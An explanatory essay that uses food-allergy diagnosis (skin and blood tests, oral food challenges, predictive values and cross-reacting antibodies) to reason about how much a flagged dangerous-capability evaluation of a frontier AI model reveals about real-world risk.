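# Positive tests and real reactions: what allergy diagnosis suggests about flagged dangerous-capability evaluations

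## Allergy tests and dangerous-capability tests: what each one measures

Many people who test positive for a food allergy can eat the food without trouble. Suppose a four-year-old girl comes out in hives after eating egg, and the clinic also tests her for several other foods. A nurse pricks her forearm through a drop of peanut extract, and within fifteen minutes a raised, itchy bump 5 mm across appears, which usually counts as a positive test. But the girl has eaten peanut butter on toast twice a week for a year, with no rash, vomiting or wheeze. Allergists would say that she has sensitisation to peanut, meaning that her body makes a certain kind of antibody against it, but not a clinical allergy, which means symptoms that come back when she eats the food. Likewise, most of the milk-sensitised infants in *Allergic sensitization among Danish infants at 13 months of age* drank cow's milk without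 symptoms.

Companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar problem. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Sometimes a model scores high enough for the company to flag it, but the score only partly settles whether anyone could do more damage with that model than without it.

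### What an allergy test detects

The antibody is immunoglobulin E, or IgE. In a sensitised person, the immune system treats a harmless food protein as a threat, and certain white blood cells make IgE that fits that protein. The IgE attaches to mast cells in the skin, lungs and gut, which causes no symptoms by itself. When the person is exposed to the protein again, it can bind several neighbouring antibodies at once and pull them together. This "cross-linking" makes the mast cell release its stored chemicals within minutes. The best known is histamine, which, according to *Enhancing allergy diagnosis*, widens blood vessels and makes them leak, tightens smooth muscle and causes itching. This produces hives in the skin and, when it happens across the whole body, can cause anaphylaxis, which can be fatal.

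A skin prick test sets off the same process on a very small scale. The prick carries a little food protein to the mast cells just below the surface, and if those cells hold matching IgE, they release histamine and a bump, or wheal, rises. The result is the wheal's width in millimetres. Because skin varies from person to person, the nurse also pricks in a positive control, a drop that should raise a wheal on anybody, and a negative control, which should raise none. *Skin Prick Tests and specific IgE tests*, from the British allergy society BSACI, sets the cut-off at a wheal at least 3 mm wider than the negative control's.

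A specific IgE test needs only a blood sample. The laboratory exposes the serum to a surface carrying peanut protein and measures how much IgE sticks to it, in kilounits per litre (kU/L). *Emerging diagnostic and therapeutic opportunities in food allergy* (Balsiger, Würgler and colleagues, 2026) reports that laboratories have traditionally counted anything above 0.35 kU/L as sensitisation, though newer assays go down to 0.1.

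The blood test measures IgE antibodies, but Balsiger and colleagues point out that the presence of antibodies does not show that they can do anything. The skin prick test does show this, since a wheal means that IgE on the skin's mast cells can activate those cells. The German *Update of the S2k guideline on the management of IgE-mediated food allergies* makes the same distinction. Neither test involves eating the food. A wider wheal or a higher IgE level makes allergy more probable, but according to *Adverse reactions to food*, neither indicates how severe a reaction would be.

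European allergists use a two-part definition of food allergy. *EAACI guidelines on the diagnosis of IgE-mediated food allergy* (Santos, Riggioni and colleagues, 2023) requires typical symptoms, usually within two hours of eating the food and again on eating it another time, and evidence of sensitisation or of allergy cells that respond to the food. Both parts are needed because either alone can be misleading. Symptoms without IgE may come from lactose intolerance, spoiled fish, a stomach infection or anxiety. IgE without symptoms may be an antibody to tree or grass pollen that also binds to a similar protein in nuts, which BSACI names as one source of irrelevant positives.

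According to Santos and colleagues, people who regularly eat normal portions of a food without symptoms are not allergic to it, and no test is needed to rule the allergy out. On that view, the clinic had no reason to test the girl for peanut allergy.

When the patient's history and test results leave the diagnosis uncertain, the allergist can arrange an oral food challenge. The patient eats increasing doses of the food at fixed intervals, under supervision, until symptoms appear or they finish the top dose without a reaction. This is the reference standard for food allergy, which means it is the best available way to establish whether a patient is allergic, and doctors judge skin and blood tests against it. It can still mislead, because a child may vomit from disliking the taste, and an antihistamine taken that morning may hide a real reaction. The challenge can also cause anaphylaxis, which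 is a large part of why doctors use skin and blood tests.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation detects

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of the tests are automated. For example, the model answers questions about how to rescue a failed laboratory procedure, and a program marks the answers. Other tests are slow and expensive, such as weeks of probing by human experts or studies in a working laboratory.

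METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that the three most common concerns were help with biological weapons (which many developers group with chemical ones), cyberattacks, and the use of models to speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that models able to speed up AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

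For each domain, a developer sets one or more capability thresholds, levels of ability at which its own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Developers mostly define these in words. A typical biology threshold is that the model could substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The thresholds are based on a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), analysts start from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and work back to the smallest set of abilities a model would need.

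No test directly measures whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Developers therefore choose tests they can run and treat a certain score as a warning line; OpenAI describes its automated tests as proxies. A result is flagged if it reaches the warning line, or if it leaves the developer unable to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, as with the hacking abilities of the Astra model in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). How much a flag means depends on the test's construct validity, which is whether it measures what people take it to measure. A written virology quiz might measure how well a model has absorbed virology papers but be weak evidence of whether it could talk a nervous beginner through an experiment.

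A flag usually leads to more testing and then a decision. If the developer concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, or might have, it must apply the matching safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an if-then rule: if the measure of risk reaches one set level, the measure of protection has to reach another. In practice, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, watches for misuse, limits who can use certain functions, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. For its most serious category, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. If Google finds that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the threshold, it may instead reset the warning line, much as an allergist might tell parents to keep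 giving their child a food despite a positive skin test because the child has eaten it without reacting.

### How good is the test?

Allergists judge how far to trust a skin test by comparing its results with those of the food challenge. Sensitivity is the share of allergic people who test positive. If 90 of 100 allergic children test positive, sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the allergy who test negative. If 80 of 100 children who can eat peanut test negative, specificity is 80%.

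Neither figure tells a parent what a parent wants to know, which is whether this child, having tested positive, is allergic. That is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are true cases in a given population. It depends heavily on the pre-test probability, or how likely the allergy was before anyone did the test. A child whose lips swelled after a peanut biscuit has a high pre-test probability. A child who got the peanut test as an extra has a low one. Writing p for the pre-test probability,

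positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

If 1,000 children take the invented test above and half of them are allergic, it finds 450 of the 500 allergic children and wrongly flags 100 of the others, so 450 of 550 positives, or 82%, are real. If only 50 of the 1,000 are allergic, a test with the same error rates finds 45 of them and wrongly flags 190 of the other 950, so only 45 of 235 positives, or 19%, are real.

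The same arithmetic should also apply to AI models. A model that improves on one already close to a threshold has a higher pre-test probability of crossing it than a small, cheap model does, so a flag on the first deserves more belief. Sensitivity and specificity are harder to work out, because a developer would need many models whose true danger was already known from a better method. In allergy diagnosis, the food challenge is that method. The equivalent for biological weapons would be to let people try to build one with a model's help, which nobody can responsibly do.

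The nearest substitute is an experiment in which volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in task, some with an AI model and some without. It measures uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with other resources such as the internet. If 20 out of 100 beginners complete the task with the internet alone and 30 out of 100 complete it with both the internet and a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that safety testing should centre on this change in what a user can do, rather than on whether a model ever produces dangerous text. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), uplift counts under most developers' policies only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

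Measured uplift also depends on the comparison. OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021, while Google measures it against a world without generative AI. A model could therefore show a lot of measured uplift while adding little to what a rival's chatbot already provides.

Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or extra training. A model that fails a hacking exercise when it can only write text may pass once it has a command line and several attempts. Training a model thoroughly to refuse dangerous questions may bring its score close to zero on a test of dangerous knowledge, much as an antihistamine may prevent a wheal in a sensitised patient. OpenAI therefore tests versions that hardly ever refuse. It also treats the result of any single round of elicitation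 as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better prompt or build a better tool. The closest parallel in allergy is probably the cofactor. Some people react to a food only if they also exercise or drink alcohol around the same time, and a test without those cofactors will not reveal the reaction.

### From signal to harm

In both fields two steps separate the test result from anybody getting hurt.

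| Link | Food allergy | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Test signal | A wheal or IgE level above the cut-off | A flagged evaluation result |
| Ability to react or to help | The body reacts when the person eats the food | The model gives real help towards severe harm, or could cause it alone |
| Exposure or attempt | The person eats enough of the food | Someone tries to cause harm with the model, or the model acts by itself |
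| Harm | Hives, vomiting, anaphylaxis | Death, injury or damage on a large scale |

Some cases drop out at each step between a positive test and serious harm. Some sensitised people cannot react to the food, some who can react never eat it, and some eat it and have only a mild reaction. *Diet and the Food Allergy Exposome Across the Lifespan* explains that severity varies with the dose, the person's threshold and any cofactors. With AI, a flagged model may turn out to be of little practical use to a would-be attacker. If it is useful, perhaps nobody with bad intentions tries to use it, or safeguards stop them; Google lists the likelihood of attempted misuse as a consideration separate from capability. An attempt may also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Meta's policy, which METR quotes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says that a model may make a threat scenario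 workable without making the catastrophe achievable.

Written as probabilities, the chain is a product:

P(harm after a positive test) = P(ability, given the signal) × P(attempt, given ability) × P(harm, given an attempt and ability)

If each of the three probabilities were one half, harm would follow one positive test in eight. But the product doesn't show which link failed, and that matters in practice. Suppose the girl has a classmate who is truly allergic to peanut and whose parents read every label. Neither child has ever had a reaction to peanut. The first link failed for her because she isn't allergic, while the second failed for him because he avoids peanut, so only she can safely accept food from a stranger. A model that has never contributed to a disaster might be like either child. The girl's record is informative because we know she has been eating peanut, but it is much harder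 to know how many people have seriously tried to cause harm with a model.

A positive result also changes what happens next. Parents remove the food and developers add safeguards, so a year without incident is weak evidence that the test was wrong. The girl's test concerns one person, whereas anyone can try to misuse a widely available model, and a risk that looks negligible for one attempt may not be negligible across all of them. The lessons of allergy medicine for flagged models therefore depend on how often a positive result fails to lead to each later step towards harm. Even if most positive allergy tests fail at the first step, we would need separate evidence to conclude that most flags in AI do too.

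## How often a positive allergy test is followed by a reaction

About a fifth to two-thirds of children with a positive peanut test are allergic, depending on the study. Much of that variation comes from which children the researchers tested, what wheal size or IgE level they counted as positive, and how they decided that a child had reacted.

### What happens during a food challenge

Clinics give a child an oral food challenge only when the child is well. *Outcome Predictors of Oral Food Challenge in Children* (Berce, Pintarič Lonzarić and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at a Slovenian hospital. Before the challenge, families kept the suspected food out of the child's diet for at least two weeks, and the child took no antihistamines for at least seven days. In *Asthma and Multi-Food Allergy Are Risk Factors for Oral Food Challenge Failure*, staff also checked heart rate, blood pressure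 and oxygen levels before every dose and kept adrenaline close at hand.

*AAAAI–EAACI PRACTALL* is the joint American and European standard for food challenges. *Diagnosing IgE-mediated food allergy* (Venter, Halken and colleagues, 2025) lists its doses as 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 mg of food protein. A peanut holds about 250 mg of protein, so the first dose is roughly a hundredth of a peanut and the last is about twelve peanuts. Many clinics use fewer steps that add up to a normal serving. The Slovenian doctors began with an eighth of a gram of peanut, tripled the dose every half hour and finished at 16 peanuts. Increasing the dose slowly gives staff a chance to see hives from a small amount before the child has eaten enough for a more serious reaction.

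The doctors also need a rule for when to stop. Odoi, Koplin and colleagues (2026), in *The vitality infant algorithm*, give the one that a Melbourne children's hospital used for one-year-olds. A challenge was positive if, within two hours of eating, the infant had any of these:

- three or more hives at once, away from where the food had touched the skin, lasting at least five minutes
- swelling around the mouth or eyes
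- vomiting
- anaphylaxis

An infant who ate every dose without these symptoms passed. If the infant refused to finish, there was no result.

Other hospitals define a reaction differently. In Slovenia, doctors did not count stomach symptoms alone as an allergic reaction and went on to the next dose. A child whose only symptom was vomiting would therefore have counted as allergic in Melbourne but possibly not in Slovenia.

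In an open challenge, everyone knows what the patient is eating. *Oral Food Challenge* describes this as the cheapest and most common form, but notes that anxiety alone may cause symptoms. Passing an open challenge rules out a reaction to the food, but an itchy mouth or a stomach ache during one is inconclusive. In a single-blind challenge, only the doctor knows what is in the dose, so the doctor's expectations can still affect the result. In a double-blind challenge, neither knows. The clinic in *Failure of introduction of food allergens after negative oral food challenge tests* hid the food in a recipe, gave it on one day and a matching placebo on another, and revealed which was which 24 hours later. Santos and colleagues recommend open challenges for most patients. They reserve double-blind challenges for research and for cases where an open challenge gives no clear answer, because disguising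 a food's taste, smell and texture takes a lot of work.

Even a double-blind food challenge can give the wrong result. Venter and colleagues report that reactions to the placebo are more common in children under 18 months with eczema, and that a fatty recipe can delay symptoms. The result also depends on the top dose, because someone who reacts only to a handful of peanuts could pass a smaller challenge and fail a larger one. In *Failure of introduction of food allergens after negative oral food challenge tests*, a child who finished the challenge had eaten the equivalent of three peanuts, compared with 16 in Slovenia.

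Challenge results also often leave out the patients most likely to react badly. The Melbourne hospital did not challenge infants who had already had anaphylaxis from the food. This caution seems reasonable, because of the 44 children who reacted in the Slovenian series, 27 had anaphylaxis and ten needed adrenaline.

### Peanut-sensitised children who ate peanut

The most informative studies test a whole group of children, whether or not anyone suspects an allergy, and then challenge those who test positive. *Allergy or tolerance in children sensitized to peanut* (Nicolaou, Poorafshar and colleagues, 2010) did this with children in Manchester followed from birth. At age eight, 110 of 933 children (11.8%) had a positive skin or blood test for peanut. Nineteen took no challenge, mostly because their families did not consent. The researchers counted another twelve as allergic without a challenge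 because they had a convincing history of reactions and either a very large wheal or a very high IgE level. The other 79 ate peanut under supervision, and seven reacted.

Nicolaou and colleagues estimated from this that 22.4% of the sensitised children were allergic (95% confidence interval 14.8% to 32.3%). So more than three-quarters of the children who tested positive could probably eat peanut.

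That is less surprising given that 45 of the 79 children who took the challenge were already eating peanut, and an allergist following the European guideline would not have tested them. The study also counted an IgE level of 0.2 kU/L as positive, rather than the traditional 0.35. The estimate is a little circular, because 12 of the 19 confirmed cases were diagnosed partly from the same skin and blood tests that the study was assessing. It would have been hard to justify feeding peanut to those 12 children.

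The HealthNuts study in Melbourne tested much younger children. It recruited about 5,300 infants, aged roughly one, at vaccination sessions between 2007 and 2011. *From Allergen Molecules to Molecular Immunotherapy of Nut Allergy* (Fuhrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists the peanut results. Of the infants, 8.9% had a wheal of at least 1 mm, 6.4% had one of at least 3 mm, and 3.0% had an allergy confirmed by a food challenge. About 34% of the infants with any wheal were therefore allergic. Among those with a wheal of at least 3 mm, the share was at most 47%, and lower if some allergic infants had smaller wheals.

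The 3.0% may be slightly high for Melbourne as a whole. *The Impact of Family History of Allergy on Risk of Food Allergy* reports that 73% of the families HealthNuts approached took part, and that participating families had more allergy, and their infants had more eczema, than families who declined.

The HealthNuts researchers also challenged a random sample of infants with no wheal, which few studies do. Odoi and colleagues report that 135 of these infants ate peanut and none reacted. This is good evidence that a flat skin test usually means no allergy, but the confidence interval for the allergy rate among such infants extends to 2.7%. They make up 91% of all infants, so a rate that high would nearly double the number of peanut-allergic infants in the city. The real rate is probably much lower, but a sample of 135 is too small to show that.

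In two later Melbourne studies that used the same 1 mm cut-off, 79 of 144 skin-positive infants (55%) reacted to peanut. Odoi and colleagues were checking a diagnostic shortcut and counted only infants who had completed a challenge. One of the two studies also required infants to test positive twice, first at a vaccination session and then at the hospital, which would have removed some of the false positives. Parents whose baby already ate peanut without a reaction may also have been less willing to go to the hospital for a challenge.

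The highest share comes from another British study, which Fuhrmann and colleagues list. Of its 1,072 children aged three to six, 30 were sensitised to peanut and 20 of those (67%) were allergic, three times the Manchester share. Far fewer children tested positive in this study than in Manchester (2.8% against 11.8%), while the share of all children who were allergic differed much less (about 1.9% against 2.6%). A looser definition of a positive test, or an older group with more pollen allergy, adds many sensitised children and few allergic ones.

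Most positive tests in everyday medicine come from children whose doctor ordered the test. *Predictive value of specific IgE for clinical peanut allergy in children* (van Veen, Dikkeschei and colleagues, 2013) covers such a group. A Dutch laboratory had found peanut IgE in 427 children, and 280 of them took part. Fifty-two (18.6%) were allergic, 190 were not, and 38 remained uncertain. Excluding the uncertain cases, 16% of the children whose family doctor had ordered the test were allergic, compared with 30% of those whose hospital paediatrician had. The researchers settled most cases from questionnaires and detailed histories, typically four years after the blood test, so their reference standard was weaker than the Manchester study's.

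| Children | What counted as positive | Share allergic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch patients, 0–18 years | IgE above 0.35 kU/L | 19% | van Veen and colleagues |
| Manchester, 8 years | Wheal of 3 mm, or IgE of 0.2 kU/L | 22% | Nicolaou and colleagues |
| HealthNuts, 1 year | Wheal of 1 mm | 34% | Fuhrmann and colleagues |
| Later Melbourne infants, 1 year | Wheal of 1 mm, challenge completed | 55% | Odoi and colleagues |
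| British children, 3–6 years | Wheal of 3 mm, or very high IgE | 67% | Fuhrmann and colleagues |

### Why a clinic's figure means something different

Hospitals also publish how many of their own food challenges end in a reaction. In the Slovenian series it was 44 of 148, or 29.7%. This figure isn't directly comparable to Manchester's 22.4%, which measures something different.

Berce and colleagues included some children among the 148 who had negative tests but a clear history of reacting. They left out children who had eaten a food without symptoms and were avoiding it only because of a positive test. Many children in Manchester could eat peanut despite a positive test, so this exclusion raises the Slovenian figure. Other choices lower it. The hospital did not challenge children who had both a history of anaphylaxis and very high IgE. After severe reactions, it also tended to postpone challenges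 until the child's test results had fallen, and by then some children had presumably outgrown the allergy.

Berce and colleagues compare their figure with 12.3% and 32.2% from two other groups. They attribute the 12.3% to stricter rules about who could safely take a challenge and to fewer patients with previous anaphylaxis. A hospital could get a figure close to 100% by challenging only children already believed to be allergic, or close to zero by challenging only those it expects to pass, but neither figure would be much evidence about the skin test.

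### From a positive test to a probability

Allergists can separate what the test adds from what they already knew by using a likelihood ratio. For a positive result, this is the share of allergic people who test positive divided by the share of non-allergic people who test positive:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

For the peanut skin test, Santos and colleagues report a pooled sensitivity of 0.84 and specificity of 0.86 at a typical cut-off of 4 mm. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.84 ÷ 0.14, or 6, meaning that a positive result is six times as common in allergic people as in non-allergic people.

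The ratio multiplies odds rather than probabilities. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 3% is odds of 3 to 97. The rule is

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If a doctor knows nothing about a one-year-old, the probability of allergy before testing is the HealthNuts figure of 3%. A positive test raises the odds from 3:97 to 18:97, a probability of about 16%. Of every 1,000 such children, 30 are allergic, and about 25 of them test positive. About 136 of the 970 who are not allergic also test positive, so only about 25 of the 161 children with positive tests are allergic.

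Suppose a second child came out in hives soon after eating a biscuit that may have contained peanut, and the doctor puts the chance of peanut allergy at 50% before testing. A positive test raises the odds from 1:1 to 6:1, or a probability of about 86%, even if the wheal is the same size as the first child's.

A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.16 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.19. If the child with the hives tests negative, the probability falls from 50% to about 16%, the same as for the unsuspected child who tested positive. That remaining probability explains why Santos and colleagues advise against ruling out an allergy on a negative test when the history strongly suggests one.

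The ratio of 6 is uncertain. It is 3.3 if we combine the pessimistic ends of the two confidence intervals and about 10 if we combine the optimistic ends, so the unsuspected child's 16% could be anything from 9% to 24%. The ratio also varies between regions. The sensitivities and specificities in the table below come from *Systematic review and meta-analyses on the accuracy of diagnostic tests* (Riggioni, Ricci and colleagues, 2023), the review behind the European guideline, and the other columns are calculated from them.

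| Peanut skin test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | 3% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 84% | 86% | 6 | 16% | 86% |
| Asia | 83% | 81% | 4.4 | 12% | 81% |
| Northern Europe | 91% | 87% | 7 | 18% | 88% |
| Australia | 50% | 97% | 17 | 34% | 94% |

The Australian row probably reflects a stricter cut-off as well as different children, since a test that misses half the allergic patients likely requires a large wheal for a positive result.

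A bigger problem with the calculation is that the pooled specificity of 86% doesn't fit the HealthNuts results. If 14% of non-allergic infants had positive skin tests, HealthNuts should have found wheals in at least that share of its infants, but it found wheals of 3 mm or more in only 6.4%. Specificity in ordinary Melbourne infants was therefore at least 93%. The pooled figure comes mostly from a different group, because about 95% of the studies in the review took place in allergy or paediatric clinics. Patients there who don't have peanut allergy may well have eczema or hay fever, which gives them a good chance of an irrelevant positive.

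Riggioni and colleagues write that sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how common the allergy is. That holds if the groups being compared contain similar kinds of allergic and non-allergic people, but here they do not seem to. So 16% is probably too low for an average Melbourne baby, and the 34% that HealthNuts observed is a better guide. Even at 34%, most positive tests in babies nobody suspected of having the allergy are wrong.

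Only 7.4% of the 149 studies explicitly reported challenging every patient, and Riggioni and colleagues rated 61% at high risk of bias in how patients moved from the test to the challenge. If doctors skip the challenge for patients with very large wheals and call them allergic, the skin test will look more accurate than it is.

### Why the history comes first

For an individual patient, the pre-test probability comes mainly from the history. The allergist asks what the child ate and how much, how soon the symptoms began, whether they occur every time the child eats the food, and whether exercise, medicine or an infection was involved. Santos and colleagues rate both the suspicion from the history and the test result as low, intermediate or high, then combine the two ratings. In their scheme, a strongly positive test with an unconvincing history indicates only "possible allergy".

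The guideline strongly recommends taking a history, based on expert opinion and low-certainty evidence, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on how accurate the history is. The Melbourne infants give some idea. Among those with a positive peanut skin test, 29 had eaten a reasonable amount of peanut at least twice, according to their parents. Twenty-three of them passed the challenge and six reacted. The parents of four of the six had mentioned a rash after the child ate peanut at home, but it was too mild to count under the study's rules. Eating a food twice is weaker evidence of tolerance than eating it every week, so these six cases do not overturn the rule that regular eating rules out allergy, though they do suggest asking about mild rashes.

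The same arithmetic is the case against panel testing, in which a laboratory tests one patient for many foods. Suppose a child is allergic to none of ten foods and each test has a 14% chance of a false positive. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 78%. In practice the errors cluster, so a child with eczema may test positive for half the foods while another child tests positive for none. Venter and colleagues advise against panels particularly for patients with eczema, who often have high total IgE.

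In countries where peanut allergy is common, Santos and colleagues make an exception and allow a peanut test for a child who has severe eczema, has reacted to egg and has not yet eaten peanut. That child's pre-test probability is well above 3%, and a negative result lets the family start peanut early, which helps prevent the allergy. Where the probability is not high, they recommend giving the child peanut promptly, without a test.

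### Cut-offs that replace the challenge

A bigger wheal indicates a higher chance of allergy, so researchers have looked for a size above which doctors can skip the challenge. The usual target is a positive predictive value of 95%, meaning that 95 of every 100 patients with wheals above that size are allergic. Santos and colleagues report that doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States can diagnose peanut allergy from a wheal of 8 mm or more, an IgE level of 15 kU/L or more, or both.

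These cut-offs differ between foods. One American study cited by Santos and colleagues put the 95% point at 7 kU/L for egg, 15 for milk and peanut, and 20 for fish. They also differ with age, since a low IgE level can mean a higher chance of allergy in a small child than in an older one. Region matters too, partly because pollen antibodies cause more irrelevant positives where birch grows. Further tests on single proteins or living blood cells can help identify these positives.

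Published cut-offs for a 95% chance of allergy differ even for a single food. Van Veen and colleagues found peanut cut-offs from 15 to 57 kU/L in earlier studies. Among their own Dutch patients, the chance of allergy did not reach 95% at any IgE level. It was 14% at 2.35 kU/L and did not reach 50% until 51 kU/L, so a Dutch child at the British and American cut-off of 15 kU/L was more likely to be non-allergic than allergic. Of the 13 children above 100 kU/L, three were not allergic.

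A test's 95% predictive value depends on how common the allergy was among patients at the clinic where it was measured. If half of a clinic's patients are allergic, a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises a patient's probability of allergy to 95%. If a family doctor uses the same cut-off on children with a 3% chance of allergy, the same result raises that chance to only 37%. Strict cut-offs also miss many allergic patients. At a cut-off of 30 kU/L, the Dutch blood test wrongly flagged only 3% of the non-allergic children, but it detected only 42% of the allergic ones.

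Tziotou, Psomiadou and colleagues (2014), in *Decision points for boiled egg challenges in Greek children*, show that a cut-off can misclassify patients when it is applied to a new group. They challenged 16 toddlers with boiled egg. All were sensitised to egg but had never eaten it, and their IgE levels to egg white ranged from 0.39 to 100 kU/L. Only two reacted, at levels of 2.25 and 3.84, both well below the usual egg cut-off of 7. The child with the highest level did not react.

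With 16 children, the true share who would react could be from about 2% to 38%, so the study is too small to set a new cut-off. The form of the egg probably mattered too. In Melbourne, where the challenge used raw egg, 83% of skin-positive infants reacted. But a cut-off would be most useful for children like the Greek ones, who had no history to guide a diagnosis, and the researchers point out that earlier studies had set the cut-offs using children with signs of allergy.

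*Peanut sensitization in a group of allergic Egyptian children* (Hossny, Gad and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar result for peanut. Six children were above both the 8 mm and the 15 kU/L cut-offs, but only three reacted when they ate peanuts. The laboratory used a different IgE method from most of the studies behind the 15 kU/L cut-off, which may explain some of the mismatch. The three reactions are also puzzling, because all of the children had been eating peanuts at home and no family had reported a problem. All six were already prone to hives, and an open challenge cannot rule out that some of the hives were a coincidence.

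Santos and colleagues conclude that doctors should use published cut-offs "only as guidance". A doctor can still arrange a challenge for a patient who tests above the cut-off but has an unconvincing history.

### The same sum for a flagged AI model

An AI evaluator would need a reference standard, a base rate and many comparable cases to turn a flagged result into a probability in this way. Evaluators currently have part of a reference standard, very little information about the base rate and very few comparable cases.

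Uplift trials on a safe stand-in task supply part of a reference standard. They are more like a food challenge that stops at a small dose than one that reaches a full serving. A model that does not help with the stand-in might still help with the real task, or the reverse.

The base rate would be the share of similar models that have the dangerous ability. Nobody has measured this, and it would change over time. HealthNuts could take four years to recruit its infants because babies in 2011 were much like babies in 2007, but a base rate from AI models of four years ago would be close to useless now. The allergy figures show how much the base rate matters. If a flag had a likelihood ratio of 6, the chance that a flagged model has the ability could be 16% or 86%, depending on the base rate, so two evaluators who agreed completely about the test could still disagree that much about the model.

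The shortage of cases is probably the hardest of the three to fix. Odoi and colleagues could check their shortcut against 740 food challenges, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Each new model also usually resembles the one before, so ten results from one company may be more like one child tested ten times than like ten children. A warning line that worked for one generation of models could also fail for the next, just as the egg cut-off failed in Greece.

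Developers could still copy one part of HealthNuts, the food challenge for infants with no wheal. If they run expensive human trials only on flagged models, they will learn something about false alarms but not how many dangerous models the tests miss. Running the same trial on a few unflagged models would begin to fill that gap.

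## Why many sensitised people do not react, and how further tests tell them apart

A sensitised person can react only if the food cross-links the IgE on their mast cells or basophils (similar cells that circulate in the blood). Often something prevents this, and the newer allergy tests check some of the steps involved separately.

### Antibodies against something else

Many people who test positive for nuts are allergic to pollen rather than nuts. Birch pollen contains a protein called Bet v 1, and hazelnut, peanut and soya contain proteins that resemble it. IgE against Bet v 1 also binds to these proteins, so a person with birch hay fever can test positive for hazelnut without being allergic to it. *The future of food allergy diagnosis* (Wong and Santos, 2024) lists a study of 161 people in which 80% of those with hazelnut allergy and 93% of those without the allergy had IgE to hazelnut's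 birch-like protein.

This kind of IgE can still make the mouth itch after raw fruit or nuts, and Santos and Brough (2017), in *Making the Most of In Vitro Tests to Diagnose Food Allergy*, mention anaphylaxis from unprocessed soya in people who reacted only to its birch-like protein. But most serious nut reactions come from storage proteins, which feed the seedling. Peanut has several proteins that bind a lot of IgE, yet two storage proteins, Ara h 2 and Ara h 6, account for 70–90% of its power to set off allergy cells, according to *The Effector Function of Allergens*.

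Other antibodies bind to the sugar chains on plant proteins. The immune system treats these chains as foreign because human proteins lack them, and pollen or an insect sting can start the response. In the European guideline, Santos and colleagues estimate that up to 30% of allergic patients have such antibodies. Some people with no food allergy have them too. *Cross-Reactivity between Schistosoma mansoni Antigens and the Latex Allergen Hev b 7* describes a study of Ghanaian schoolchildren whose high peanut IgE was probably a response to parasitic worms. The researchers found no evidence of peanut allergy among them.

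These antibodies rarely matter, probably because a mast cell responds only when the allergen links at least two antibodies. A protein with a single sugar chain has only one place for these antibodies to attach, so it can't link them. The blood test still detects them, but the skin test raises no wheal. *Apple allergy* suggests treating that combination of results as a clue. A laboratory can also test the blood against bromelain, a pineapple enzyme that carries the chains. A positive result shows that the patient has the sugar antibodies, but *Inhibition of cross-reactive carbohydrate determinants (CCDs) enhances the accuracy* warns that the patient may also have IgE to the food's proteins.

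Proteins with several sugar chains could in principle cause a reaction, and Kaulfürst-Soboll, Mertens and colleagues (2011), in *Reduction of Cross-Reactive Carbohydrate Determinants in Plant Foodstuff*, described whether they do as a longstanding debate. Among animal sugars, one clear exception is alpha-gal, which is found in the meat of mammals and can cause anaphylaxis, often two to six hours after a meal.

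### Weak, outnumbered or blocked antibodies

Some children have IgE to peanut storage proteins and can still eat peanut. *Peanut diversity and specific activity are the dominant IgE characteristics* (Hemmings, Niazi and colleagues, 2021) compared the antibodies of 50 peanut-allergic children with those of 40 sensitised children who could eat peanut.

One difference was how many peanut proteins the antibodies recognised. The researchers measured this across six proteins with an index borrowed from ecology:

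H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the child's IgE that binds to protein i. A child whose IgE all binds to one protein scores 0, and one whose IgE is split evenly between two proteins scores 0.69. The allergic children averaged 0.89 and the tolerant ones 0.16. When the researchers calculated the same index across 112 allergens of all kinds, the two groups scored about the same, so the difference was specific to peanut.

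The allergic children's IgE also stayed more tightly bound to peanut when the researchers added a salt that loosens antibodies. But the two groups overlapped a good deal, and the link between tight binding and mast cell activation was weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

A third difference was the share of a child's total IgE that targeted peanut. The median was 5.0% in the allergic children and 0.8% in the tolerant ones. Mast cells have a limited number of places where IgE can bind. If antibodies to dust mites and grass take up most of them, two peanut antibodies are less likely to sit close enough together for a peanut protein to link them. The absolute amount of peanut IgE still mattered, and it correlated strongly (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation) with how much a child's plasma made mast cells respond to peanut.

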